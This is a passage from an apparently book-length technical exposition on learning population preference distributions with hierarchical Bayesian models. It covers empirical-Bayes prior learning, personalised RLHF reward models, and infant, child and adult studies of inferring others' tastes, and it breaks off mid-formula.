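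Suppose the railway clerk simulates 1,000 passengers. Of these, 500 value an hour at £30, 300 at £10 and 200 at nothing, and each chooses twice between the trains at an extra fare of £10. About 388 passengers from the first group, 75 from the second and 14 from the third will buy two fast tickets. So 81 per cent of the simulated passengers who buy two fast tickets value an hour at £30, which is also the posterior probability from Bayes' rule. The clerk could count the passengers with each record when there are only two choices, but 16 choices among five options give about 150 billion possible records, so the network has to generalise from the records in the simulation to similar ones.

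The network's output depends on the simulated population. If only 20 per cent of the simulated passengers had valued an hour at £30 and half had valued it at nothing, the network would have learned to output 58 per cent for the same two tickets. The clerk could not tell from the output that the real passengers came from a different population.

### Learning the prior in rounds

The method in *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* learns the prior from the observed people while it trains the network. It relies on the identity that the right prior equals the average of everyone's posteriors:

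1. Draw tastes from a broad prior, simulate choices, and train the network on them.
2. Pick an observed person at random, give the network that person's real choices, and draw a set of tastes from the distribution it returns.
3. Simulate the choices of an imaginary person with those tastes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, train the network again on the imaginary people, and go back to step 2.

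Step 2 samples from the average of the posteriors without needing a formula for it. The learned prior can therefore have two separate peaks even if each individual's distribution has only one. Because the method needs only simulated records, the researchers could also apply it to measles outbreaks in 40 British cities, treating each city as an individual.

The paper's convergence result uses Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance between two distributions, which is zero when they are the same and larger the more they differ. With unlimited data and exact posteriors, each round brings the learned prior closer to the true one by at least the current distance between the predicted and actual distributions of choices. If the starting prior is a finite distance from the true one, these reductions have a finite total, so the predicted choices converge on the actual ones. The starting distance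 would be infinite if the starting prior ruled out tastes that some people have.

The prior itself converges only if different priors always produce different distributions of choices. A stronger version of this condition also limits how slowly it converges. For some number λ, above 0 and at most 1, the distance between any two priors must be at most 1/λ times the distance between the distributions of choices they produce. After t rounds, the distance to the true prior is then at most (1 − λ)ᵗ times the initial distance. If λ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than 0.1 per cent of its initial value. If λ is 0.05, ten rounds are only guaranteed to reduce it to about 60 per cent.

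The condition fails when each person chooses once between A and B. If half the people choose A and the starting prior already predicts this, the average of the posteriors equals the starting prior. Training then leaves the prior unchanged, however polarised the population is.

In practice, the posteriors are only approximate. The researchers tested the method on five simulators with known parameters, using networks that returned normal distributions without correlations. They deliberately started from a wrong prior, and learning the prior removed between 35 and almost 100 per cent of the extra error it caused.

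### The camera study

The test on real choices used a survey in which each person chose from 16 menus of digital cameras, each with the option of buying none. The taste parameters were weights on features such as brand and price, and the choice rule was softmax. The fixed prior gave most weights a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and assumed that everyone disliked higher prices. The researchers gave each method everyone's first few choices and compared the probabilities the methods assigned to choices 13 to 16.

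Fitting each person separately predicted poorly when there were few choices to learn from. The broad fixed prior did best in those cases, and the learned prior did best only with 9 to 12 choices. In the measles study, the learned prior's gains were also clearest with longer histories.

This seems to contradict the claim that population knowledge helps most when there is little data. The earlier shrinkage example supported that claim, but it used the true population parameters. In the camera study, when the learner had only two choices from the person it was predicting, it also had only two from each other person, so it had the least information about the population when that information would have been most useful.

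The paper similarly explains that a learned prior helps once each person's data contain enough information to show how the estimates should shrink. This is probably part of the answer, but a lack of information alone would not make the learned prior worse than the broad one. When records are short, each posterior stays close to the prior, so the learned prior should move only slowly from its starting point and predict about as well as the broad one. Since it predicted worse, something must have moved it in the wrong direction.

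Errors in the network could have caused this, because each round trains on people simulated from the previous network's output. Overconfidence could also have caused it, because the method treats its estimate of the population as certain, like the learner who saw ten people choose AA and ruled out B-lovers. The study doesn't show which mattered more.

It also doesn't test the clerk's situation, where regular passengers have long records and the newcomer has a short one. To test that, the researchers would have to learn the prior from all 16 choices of some people, then use it to predict other people's choices after seeing one or two. So despite the camera result, population knowledge can still help most when a newcomer's record is short, but only if other people's records are long enough to provide it.

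### One reward for everybody

Developers of language models often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model is a utility function represented by a neural network. It usually predicts choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which is softmax with two options.

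Most developers fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer a detailed answer to a brief one by 2 units, and the other 40 per cent prefer the brief one by 2 units. Together, they choose the detailed answer 58 per cent of the time. The single reward that best fits these choices is 0.31 units higher for the detailed answer, a mild preference that no user has. A language model trained to maximise this reward would give everyone detailed answers, including the 40 per cent who strongly prefer brief ones.

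An averaged reward can also lead to an outcome nobody wants. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated a maze in which different users wanted an agent to go to different places. When they trained the agent on a single reward, it went to a place that suited none of the users.

### A latent variable for each user

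Variational preference learning (VPL) gives the reward model a second input, a short list of numbers, z, that represents the user. This list is a latent variable, which means nobody observes it and the model has to infer it.

An encoder network takes a few of the user's comparisons and returns a normal distribution over z. A reward network takes a new answer and a z drawn from that distribution, and returns the answer's reward for that user. The two networks train together on the records of many users. Their training score rises when the rewards predict a user's other choices, and falls as the distribution of z moves away from a standard normal prior.

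The encoder performs amortised inference, but training it doesn't require simulated people with known tastes, only comparisons grouped by person. The prior over z stays fixed, so the model stores what it learns about the population in the reward network, which maps each value of z to a reward function. If most users like detail, the network will learn to map most values of z to reward functions that favour detail.

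Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users who each chose answers by one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. Each new user made two to eight comparisons. With two types of user and a small language model, VPL predicted 75 per cent of choices, compared with 50 per cent for a single reward. With four types, the figures were 61 and 53 per cent. The researchers had removed comparisons on which all the users agreed, so a single reward had little to learn from. VPL still did better than a single reward when they reversed a quarter of each new user's choices.

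Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder can become useless. If the reward network predicts well enough from the answers alone, training can push every user's distribution of z back to the prior, which removes the penalty. The model then treats all users alike, as a single reward does. To detect this, they reversed all of a user's choices and checked whether the encoder's output changed.

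Kim and Kim tested VPL on four simulated types of user. It failed in this way at every setting they tried, and predicted about 57 per cent of choices correctly, the same as a single reward. They therefore trained the encoder to give opposite values of z to users with opposite choices, which raised accuracy to about 62 per cent.

The improvement may not carry over to other models. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that Kim and Kim's approach with smaller language models correctly predicted 53 per cent of choices with two types of user and 59 per cent with four. On PersonalLLM, a test with more varied simulated users, it predicted 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

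### Shared rewards and personal weights

Another approach gives everyone the same few reward functions and lets each user weight them differently:

r(user, answer) = w₁ × φ₁(answer) + w₂ × φ₂(answer) + …

This is the same weighted sum as in the mixed logit, except that the model also learns which features to use. Suppose φ₁ measures detail and φ₂ measures formality. A detailed, casual answer scores 3 and 0, and a brief, formal one scores 0 and 2. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values the first answer at 2.4 and the second at 0.4, and chooses the first with probability 0.88. A user with the weights reversed chooses the first with probability 0.27.

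*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) learn the shared functions and the existing users' weights together. For a new user, they keep the functions fixed and estimate only the weights. This last step is easy because, with the functions fixed, the search can't get stuck at an inferior local peak.

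LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to one, so a population split between people who love detail and people who hate it needs one function for each camp. Shenfeld and colleagues allow negative weights, so a single function can represent both camps. But different sets of functions can produce identical predictions if the weights change to compensate, so a learned function may not match any simple taste. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) addresses the problem of interpretation by separating what users' rewards have in common from what differs between them.

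Shenfeld and colleagues first tested their method, PReF, on 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as a liking for concise or informal answers. A language model judged whether each user would prefer the personalised answer or another language model's ordinary one. After five comparisons from a new user, PReF's answers won 77 per cent of the time and VPL's 78 per cent. After 20, PReF's won 85 per cent of the time and VPL's 80 per cent. The difference may be due to VPL's amortised inference. PReF fits the weights to each new user's choices, while VPL relies on an encoder that may not make good use of longer records.

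PReF also chooses its questions, asking about the pair of answers for which its prediction is most uncertain. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

The researchers then recruited 28 real volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF used the first 15 comparisons to estimate a volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between an ordinary answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and a version adapted to those weights. The adapted version won 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 77 per cent. PReF had learned the shared reward functions entirely from simulated users, yet they were of some use with real newcomers.

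The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from personalisation. If most of the volunteers liked longer answers than GPT-4o usually gives, making the answers longer for everybody would have won many of the same comparisons. Giving each volunteer some answers adapted to another volunteer's weights would have tested this.

A user's weights are uncertain with so few comparisons, so *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a full posterior for them. In simulations, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 88.9 per cent of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2 per cent after 25. The simulated users came from the same prior that the method assumed, so this checks the calculation but not whether the prior suits real people. *PerSPL* (2026) tries to make up for the shortage of data by predicting how each user would judge answers that nobody has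 compared, and also training on those predictions.

### Learning from a simulated population

A language model can also infer a user's preferences itself, from the user's earlier comparisons in its prompt. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) train a model to do this in *FSPO*. They sample a user, put a few of that user's comparisons in the prompt, and train the model to favour the answer the same user preferred for a different question. Once trained on many users, the model can adapt to a new one without further training. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer.

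The practice users were all simulated. For general questions, Singh and colleagues created 1,500 characters who varied in age, sex and location, and had language models choose answers for them. At first, these choices were nearly random, because a short description rarely determines which of two answers a character would prefer. The researchers added details until the choices became consistent. They also checked how much the characters disagreed with one another, and regenerated data when they disagreed too much.

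The last step amounts to choosing the population distribution by hand. This may well make the model easier to train, but it also removes some of the polarisation a real population might have. A model trained on these characters could be slow to recognise a newcomer whose tastes are far from everyone else's.

On held-out simulated users, another language model preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 82.6 per cent of the time, or 90.3 per cent when the personalised model first wrote a description of the user. VPL was preferred to the original model 67.3 per cent of the time. Ordinary preference training, apparently with no information about the user, reached 72.4 per cent, so about two thirds of the gain from 50 to 82.6 per cent didn't require personalisation.

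Singh and colleagues also ran a test with 50 real people and 11 questions. The participants preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68 per cent of the time, and to those of a model trained on varied answers 72 per cent of the time. Neither comparison model had ordinary preference training, so we can't tell from this test how much the personal information added.

Simulated users' preferences also depend on which model simulates them. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) had two language models judge the same 378,000 comparisons on behalf of 1,050 simulated students. When neither model was indifferent, they agreed on the student's preference 80.7 per cent of the time.

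### How much the learned population adds

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon et al., 2026) combines a latent variable with shared rewards. An encoder represents each user as a normal distribution, which narrows as the user makes more comparisons. Each shared reward function also has a normal distribution in the same space, and functions closer to a user receive more weight for that user. The prior for a new user is an equal mixture of the functions' distributions. The model learns these distributions from existing users, so the prior reflects the tastes found in that population.

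The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly for users left out of training. PersonalLLM's users are simulated, and the table uses the version in which they differ most. PRISM contains real people's judgements, with an average of under six conversations per person. PAL gives each user an ideal point and predicts that they will prefer answers close to it.

| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | PRISM (real people) |
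|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 90.5 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 86.9 | 58.8 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 59.7 |
| PAL | 89.3 | 60.8 |
| Lee and colleagues, standard normal prior | 91.4 | 60.3 |
| Lee and colleagues, learned prior | 95.1 | 61.6 |

Two of the earlier methods did worse than a single reward on both data sets. The version with the learned prior did best, and replacing that prior with a standard normal removed most of its advantage. So in this model, knowledge of the population mattered more than giving each user a latent variable. But the best version beat a single reward by 4.6 percentage points for simulated users and only 1.4 for real people. PersonalLLM builds its users by combining existing reward models, which suits methods that assume a weighted sum of rewards.

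On the same PersonalLLM data, PReF predicted 94.4 per cent of choices for users in its training data but only 81.1 per cent for new users.

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons from each new PRISM user between one and nine. Their method's lead over PAL, the closest rival, was largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user had made only one comparison. This test is closer to the clerk's situation than the camera study is, because it shortened the new users' records without reducing what the model had learned about the population. The result gives only modest support to the idea that population knowledge helps most when a newcomer's record is short, because PAL also shares information between users.

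The predicted probabilities improved more than accuracy, which measures only whether the model gave the chosen answer a probability above one half. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points with a single reward to 2.7. Once a language model had processed the comparisons, amortised inference estimated a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that fit each user separately took 83 to 114 milliseconds.

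A model's accuracy may be near 60 per cent even if it has learned its users' preferences well. If two answers differ by only 0.5 units of utility for the person choosing, even an exact model of that person's tastes would predict the choice correctly just 62 per cent of the time. Showing the same people the same pairs twice would show how much of the error comes from inconsistent choices.

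## How children and adults infer what other people prefer

The hierarchical model describes what a learner should conclude from other people's choices, which may differ from how people actually reason. A clerk who ignored the ten regular passengers would make worse forecasts, but that wouldn't make the formula wrong. People whose answers match the formula may also have reached them in some other way.

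Most of the evidence concerns how people infer one person's tastes from that person's choices. People could be good at this without ever learning how tastes vary across a group, which is a separate part of the model.

### A puppet and a box of toys

*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) used the mixed logit to explain several experiments with young children. In one of them, by Tamar Kushnir and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. Depending on the child, red discs made up 100, 50 or 18 per cent of the toys in the box, and any others were blue plastic flowers. The experimenter then put out a red disc, a blue flower and an unfamiliar yellow cylinder, and asked which one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time.

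| Share of the box that was Squirrel's toy | Chance of five in a row without a preference | Times children picked that toy, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.0002 | 1.67 |

Squirrel did the same thing in all three versions, so the children must have taken account of what else was in the box. Bayes' rule requires this, because Squirrel is certain to take five red discs from a box of only red discs, whatever Squirrel likes. Under softmax, the box with few red discs also gives more information about how strong the preference is. A squirrel that values a disc 4 units more than a flower is 7.4 times as likely to take five discs from that box as one that values it 2 units more. With the half-and-half box, it is only 1.7 times as likely.

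The model's mean squared error was 0.008, so its predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points. Its one free parameter, the variance of tastes, hardly affected the fit. The main discrepancy was in the first row, where the children picked Squirrel's toy about half the time and the model predicted one third. This could be chance, but Lucas and colleagues also suggest that the children thought Squirrel could have done something other than take a toy. Adding one unseen option to each choice improved the model's fit. They made this change after seeing the data, but the explanation can be tested. If children know that Squirrel has to take something, their preference for the red disc should disappear.

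Jane Hu and colleagues later tested a prediction of the model with 31 preschool children. The children watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet picked B more often in total, so children who simply counted choices would have ranked B above A, but 86 per cent said that the puppet would prefer A to B. When the alternative was a new toy, 82 per cent expected the puppet to prefer A, 57 per cent B and 36 per cent C. The children seem to have judged the strength of a preference by its consistency, as softmax implies.

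### Crackers and broccoli

The puppet experiments show how children learn about one individual, but children also need some idea of how much individuals differ. *Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997) studied this with 159 infants, 93 per cent of whom preferred goldfish crackers to raw broccoli. An adult tasted both foods in front of each infant. For half the infants, she showed pleasure at the broccoli and disgust at the crackers. She then held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked for some.

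When the adult had liked the broccoli, 12.5 per cent of the 14-month-olds who gave her anything gave her broccoli, compared with 69 per cent of the 18-month-olds. When she had liked the crackers instead, 72 per cent of the younger infants and 76 per cent of the older ones gave her crackers. The younger infants seemed to offer what they liked themselves, while the older ones offered what she liked.

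The 12.5 per cent is one infant out of eight, and the 69 per cent is 18 out of 26. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but the eight younger infants may not have been typical. Most 14-month-olds gave the adult nothing, including 81 per cent of those who had seen her enjoy the broccoli. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some of the infants who gave nothing had noticed that the adult's tastes differed from their own and didn't know how to respond. Others may not have understood the request.

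### One taste for everybody, or one each

Lucas and colleagues explain the change between 14 and 18 months as a rational response to more data. Their simple model assumes that everybody has the same tastes, so every choice the infant has seen is evidence about what the adult wants, and most of those choices are the infant's own. Their flexible model assumes that each person has separate tastes, so the only evidence about the adult is her reaction to the two foods.

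The flexible model can fit any family, but because it spreads its probability widely, it gives less to any particular one. Suppose a child picks crackers over broccoli 80 per cent of the time and a sibling 60 per cent. In both models, every probability of picking crackers is equally likely at first. A stranger then picks broccoli once, and the child predicts the stranger's next choice.

| Choices seen from each child | Odds for shared tastes, before the stranger chooses | Stranger picks crackers next | Same, if shared tastes start at 0.9 |
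|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 1 to 2.4 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1 to 19 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The odds in the second column assume that the two models start equally likely. After five choices each, the difference between the children could easily be noise, so the evidence slightly favours shared tastes. After a hundred choices each, the difference is hard to explain as noise. The forecast for the stranger therefore moves towards crackers at first and then back towards broccoli.

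The simulations by Lucas and colleagues show the same rise and fall. They gave a simulated infant ten times as many of its own choices as of a parent's or a sibling's. The real infants showed no sign of the early rise, although the experiment tested only two ages. Giving the simple model a prior probability of 0.9 brought the predictions closer to the infants' behaviour.

This shows that accumulating evidence could make a rational learner change its mind as the infants apparently did. It is much weaker evidence that the infants changed their minds for this reason. Lucas and colleagues already knew the result, and chose the foods, their features and the family's tastes by hand. They had no measure of how many disagreements an infant sees between 14 and 18 months. Because they could make these choices and adjust the prior, matching two percentages is not a demanding test. Better memory or a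 better grasp of the adult's request might also explain the change.

The flexible model keeps the population distribution fixed. A learner that also estimated this distribution might still give the adult crackers. Suppose people choose crackers 70 per cent of the time on average. Under the marbles formula, if people are much alike (α = 10), a stranger who has picked broccoli once will pick crackers next with probability 7/11, or 0.64. If they differ sharply (α = 0.5), the probability is 0.23. Offering broccoli is therefore the better answer only if tastes vary a lot or the adult's reaction is stronger evidence than a single choice. It probably was, since she spent about ten seconds showing her feelings about each food.

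### Other explanations for the infants' behaviour

Infants could pass the broccoli test without understanding that tastes are personal. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* points out that they only have to remember that this adult and broccoli go together. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs* that an infant might instead think broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children. This would be a belief about two populations, similar to letting the average taste depend on age. An infant who held it would predict the same tastes for every adult, so a second adult with the opposite tastes would help to test it.

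Failing the test does not prove that younger infants think everyone has the same tastes. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, Liu and Sun (2018) repeatedly showed 13-month-olds an actor who preferred one object to another, then changed the objects' colours and positions. The infants looked longer when the same actor switched to the other object, which suggests surprise, but they did not expect a new actor to share the first one's preference. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes a study by Egyed and colleagues in which 14-month-olds kept track of particular people's reactions to objects, as long as nobody addressed the infants directly.

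These results are some evidence against an early stage in which infants assume that everyone has the same preferences, but they don't rule it out. Looking times and offers of food measure different things, and infants may find it easier to notice a difference between two adults than to offer someone a food that they themselves dislike.

The evidence is clearer for older children. *Understanding others' preferences* describes a food game in which children from three societies competed with a partner. From the age of five, they avoided their favourite food when the partner liked it too, and usually took a food that only they could reach. When the partner's tastes differed, they chose their favourite. The partners had shown no emotion while eating, so the children couldn't have relied on smiles or disgust. The same study found no evidence that any of four great ape species took a competitor's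 preferences into account.

### Teaching infants that people disagree

If evidence of disagreement causes the change, showing infants more of it should make the change happen earlier. Repacholi and Gopnik found that infants with siblings did no better on the broccoli test than those without, but few of the infants had siblings. Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015) tested the idea directly with infants aged 14 to 17 months in *Learning to reason about desires*.

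Fifty-five infants first took a version of the broccoli test, and the 40 who failed it continued in the study. Half of them watched two adults who liked opposite toys, and an adult whose taste in food was the opposite of the infant's. The other half watched two adults who liked the same toys, and an adult who shared the infant's taste in food. All 40 then took the test again with new foods, once immediately and once the next day.

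| Infants who gave the adult the food she liked | Same day | Next day |
|---|---|---|
| Saw people disagree | 7 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Saw people agree | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Infants chosen because they failed once may do better the second time by luck, but this would have affected both groups. The first group might also have merely learned to give people the opposite of what they liked themselves. To test this, Doan and colleagues trained another 20 infants in the same way but, on the second day, had the adult like the same food as the infant. Thirteen gave her that food, which is not significantly more than half but differs significantly from what a habit of giving opposites would produce.

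The researchers had not predicted that the improvement would appear only on the second day. They suggest that sleep helped, or that the first test gave the infants another example of disagreement. The effect needs replicating, as they acknowledge, because it appeared on only one of two tests, with 20 infants in each group.

If the effect is real, this study comes closer than the other infant studies to showing that people learn an overhypothesis. The infants seem to have learned something about how people differ over food from disagreement about toys. But the adult in the final test had also been in the training, so the experiment didn't test what the infants would expect of a newcomer.

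### Adults predicting four artificial players

Researchers can collect far more predictions from adults than from children. In the first experiment in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, 83 students made 160 predictions each as they watched four computer-controlled players divide points between themselves and someone else. One player was programmed to raise the combined total, one to raise only its own points, one to get ahead of the other person, and one to throw its own points away.

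The study compared several accounts of how the students made their predictions. In the continuous model, a student starts with a normal distribution over the weights a player puts on their own points and on the other person's, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice. The alternatives included over 15,000 models in which the student considers only a few types of player. These models covered every set of three or four types from a grid of 25, and some sets of five or six.

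The score is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the students' predictions, so lower is better.

| Model of the student | Score | Typical probability given to a student's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous tastes | 5,811 | 0.65 |
| Best set of types | about 8,470 | 0.53 |
| Every prediction 50:50 | 9,205 | 0.50 |
| Starting beliefs that never change | 10,684 | 0.45 |
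| Considers only the last choice | 12,058 | 0.40 |
| Knows the four true types and their shares | 17,381 | 0.27 |

The study's chance score of 13,272 makes the other models look better than they are. It is almost exactly what a model would score if it drew each probability at random between 0 and 1. A model that gave every prediction a probability of one half would do better, scoring 9,205. The best set of types does only slightly better than that, and several of the other models do worse.

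The continuous model outperforms the types by more than its extra parameters can explain. A finer grid doesn't explain the difference either, since a version restricted to the same 25 points did about as well as one with 441.

The last row shows the difference between how people should reason and how they do. There were only four types of player, so a learner who knew this would have predicted the players very well, but it predicted the students badly because nobody had told the students about the types. The result doesn't contradict the economists who sort people into types, because they describe the people who choose, while this experiment is about what observers think.

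Even the continuous model covers only the lower levels of the hierarchy. It gives each student one set of starting beliefs for all four players. A student who had learned that the first three players varied widely should have started with broader beliefs about the fourth, but the model cannot represent this.

### What people expected of one another

In the second experiment in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, 73 students played with each other. They alternated between choosing and predicting, and after each prediction they saw what the other person had chosen. Every choice was between two options, each giving the chooser and the partner 1 to 5 points apiece, so 625 different games were possible. Each student made about 60 choices and 60 predictions, with eight seconds for each.

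The best of the study's 526 candidate utility functions has seven parameters. Four are weights on one's own points, the partner's points, being behind and being ahead. The other three are exponents that let the effects grow faster or slower than the number of points. The function's BIC was better by 17 than that of the next best function with a different number of parameters, and by 2,118 than that of the standard model of inequality aversion.

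Even so, no single functional form fitted every student best. When the researchers allowed a second form, which measures points as gains or losses from the midpoint of 3, it fitted 37 of the 73 students better. A single form was still a good approximation, achieving 95.4 per cent of the improvement over chance that came from giving each student their own best form.

The same people made both the choices and the predictions, so the study could compare the group's tastes with what its members expected before seeing anyone choose.

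| Average weight | Choosers' tastes | Predictors' starting beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Partner's points | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The students correctly expected self-interest to dominate but underestimated by how much. On inequality aversion, they expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, as most economists have also found, but 68 per cent of choosers in this group minded being ahead more than being behind.

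The predictions were also noisier than the choices, so the sizes of the weights are hard to compare between the two columns, but the order of the weights within each column can still be compared. In simulations of students with known tastes, the method estimated the group's average dislike of being ahead with almost no bias. It was less reliable for individuals, with a correlation of 0.60 between true and estimated values.

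The group may have been unusual. The students took part for course credit, and they knew they might meet the same partner again. A third of choosers put a negative weight on their partner's points, and 11 per cent put a negative weight on their own. In the study, these count as antisocial and self-sacrificing preferences, but some may reflect careless answers under time pressure or playing to win. The predictors' beliefs might have been more accurate for people dividing real money.

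The study's headline figure, that people value their own points about nine times as much as a stranger's, also needs careful interpretation. It averages the ratios of only 30 students, after excluding those with negative weights. On average, the same students put 75.5 per cent of their combined weight on their own points, a ratio of about three to one. A few students who put almost no weight on the stranger's points could explain the difference, because their ratios would be very large.

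### One's own taste as a sample of one

People who have never seen anyone else choose still know their own preferences, and they are members of the population too. People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices. Ross, Greene and House named this the false consensus effect in 1977, after finding that students who agreed to walk around campus wearing a large sign thought most others would agree, while those who refused thought most would refuse.

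The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that some of this is rational. If a person regards themselves as exchangeable with everyone else, their own choice is as informative as anybody's. Suppose two people initially consider every possible share of people who like A equally likely. The one who likes A should then expect two thirds of others to like A, and the one who likes B should expect one third to like A. Their estimates differ because they have different data, and neither has made a mistake.

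Predicting that a stranger will share one's own taste works quite well for someone who knows nothing else. If 70 per cent of people like A and everybody predicts this way, 58 per cent of their predictions will be right.

This difference should shrink quickly as people learn about others. After both have seen ten people split evenly between A and B, the person who likes A should expect 54 per cent of others to like A, and the person who likes B should expect 46 per cent to like A. People project too much if they give their own taste more weight than the evidence justifies.

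That weight can be greater than the weight of one stranger's observed choices, because people usually know their own tastes better. In the earlier shrinkage example, tastes had a variance of 1, and the average of two observations added noise with a variance of 2. When estimating the population mean, someone who knows their own taste exactly should count it three times as heavily as the average of two observations of a stranger.

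Some experiments have found more projection than this can explain. Krueger and Clement showed in 1994 that people's own answers to personality questions still affected their estimates when they knew that 20 randomly chosen others had all given the same answer. By the calculation above, a person's own answer should then change their estimate by only about 4 percentage points. Telling people about the bias didn't remove it. But Engelmann and Strobel found in 2000 that the excess projection disappeared when people received representative information about others' choices and were rewarded for accurate estimates.

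The game between students showed no sign of projection. The correlation between a student's own weight on the partner's points and the weight they expected in others was 0.03, and for the other three weights it ranged from −0.07 to 0.08. With only 73 students, the true value of the first correlation could be as high as about 0.26, and errors in the estimated weights would make any correlation look weaker than it is. The rational account also predicts a correlation near zero for adults who have already watched many people divide things.

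Young children seem to project their own preferences onto others selectively. In an experiment by Fawcett and Markson, two-year-olds met one adult who shared their taste in toys and another who didn't. Each adult then looked at a hidden object and called it her favourite. The children were more likely to rely on the like-minded adult's judgement when the hidden object was another toy than when it was food. The mixed logit predicts this pattern if toys share more features with each other than with food, though the children's choices were more extreme than Lucas and colleagues' model predicted.

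The 14-month-olds with the crackers may therefore have been reasonable to assume at first that the adult shared their taste. Nearly all infants prefer crackers, so their own taste would have been a good guide to another infant's. They erred by still relying on it after the adult had shown disgust.

### From a group to a new member

None of these experiments taught people how tastes varied in an unfamiliar group and then asked them what a new member would like. The study of imaginary tribes by Nisbett and colleagues comes close, but its participants generalised from one member to the whole tribe, and they judged physical traits rather than preferences. The experts who wrongly expected the American public to be as loss averse as students were applying what they knew about one population to another, but nobody had controlled what the experts had seen.

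Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, describes how someone could learn other people's moral preferences from their choices. In a simulated society of 20 people, each person gives different weights to six principles, such as favouring relatives, favouring one's own group or valuing everyone. A hierarchical learner infers the groups and each person's weights from up to 2,000 actions and judgements. It quickly learns the values of its relatives and its own group, but its estimates for the other group remain very uncertain because it rarely observes that group's choices. The simulation shows that this inference is possible but doesn't test whether people make it.

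An experiment could test this by reusing the earlier example of how a learner discovers polarisation, showing some participants the ten matching pairs of choices and others the ten mixed pairs. All participants would then see a new member pick A and predict that member's second choice. Those who had seen the matching pairs should be much more confident of a second A than the others. People who learn only a group's average taste would make the same prediction whichever pairs they had seen.

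## Checking the predictions and deciding which population a person belongs to

A fitted model produces forecasts for newcomers even when its assumptions are wrong. Researchers can catch many mistakes with four checks, but these work less well when everyone in the study holds the same false belief, when tastes change from day to day, or when a taste is rare. The learner also has to decide which population a newcomer belongs to, and data alone can't fully settle that.

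### Recovering tastes that the researcher already knows

The first check uses simulated people. The researcher picks population parameters, draws people from that population and simulates their choices, using the same menus and the same number of choices per person as in the real study. The researcher then fits the model to these choices and checks whether the estimates match the parameters used in the simulation.

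Repeating this with new simulated people helps show what is wrong. If the estimates miss the true value in the same direction every time, the likely causes are a programming mistake, too few random draws or an influential prior. If they scatter widely around it, either there is too little data or the menus can't identify the parameter.

Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian estimator for Logit Mixtures with inter- and intra-consumer heterogeneity*, used this check to study people whose tastes change between choices. Two thousand simulated people each chose eight times between three cars and buying nothing. How much they valued a large car or an electric one varied from person to person and from one choice to the next. One model assumed each person's tastes were stable, and another let them change. The table gives the results, in the study's units of price, for the case where changes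 within a person were twice as large as differences between people.

| Quantity | True value | Model with stable tastes | Model with changing tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of a large car | 2.49 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| Spread between people, large car | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Spread between people, electric car | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Spread within a person, large car | 1.99 | not included | 1.95 |
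| Covariance of tastes for domestic and dark cars | 0.074 | 0.040 | 0.044 |

The model with stable tastes underestimated the value of a large car by 10 per cent. It also overstated how much people differ over electric cars. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the model counting changes within a person as differences between people. But the model understated the differences for large cars, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

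In the last row, the better model recovered only about 60 per cent of the covariance even though its structure was correct, and doubling the number of people didn't help. A researcher with eight real choices per person should therefore be wary of using this model to infer a taste for dark cars from a taste for domestic ones.

Passing this check shows only that the fitting works, because the simulated people follow the model's own equation and choice rule, and real people may not.

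### Comparing the individuals with the population

The second check uses the identity behind empirical Bayes, that the right prior equals the average of everyone's posteriors. For real data, the average posterior at any taste w is

p(w) × Σₕ (actual share of people with record h / P(h)) × P(h | w)

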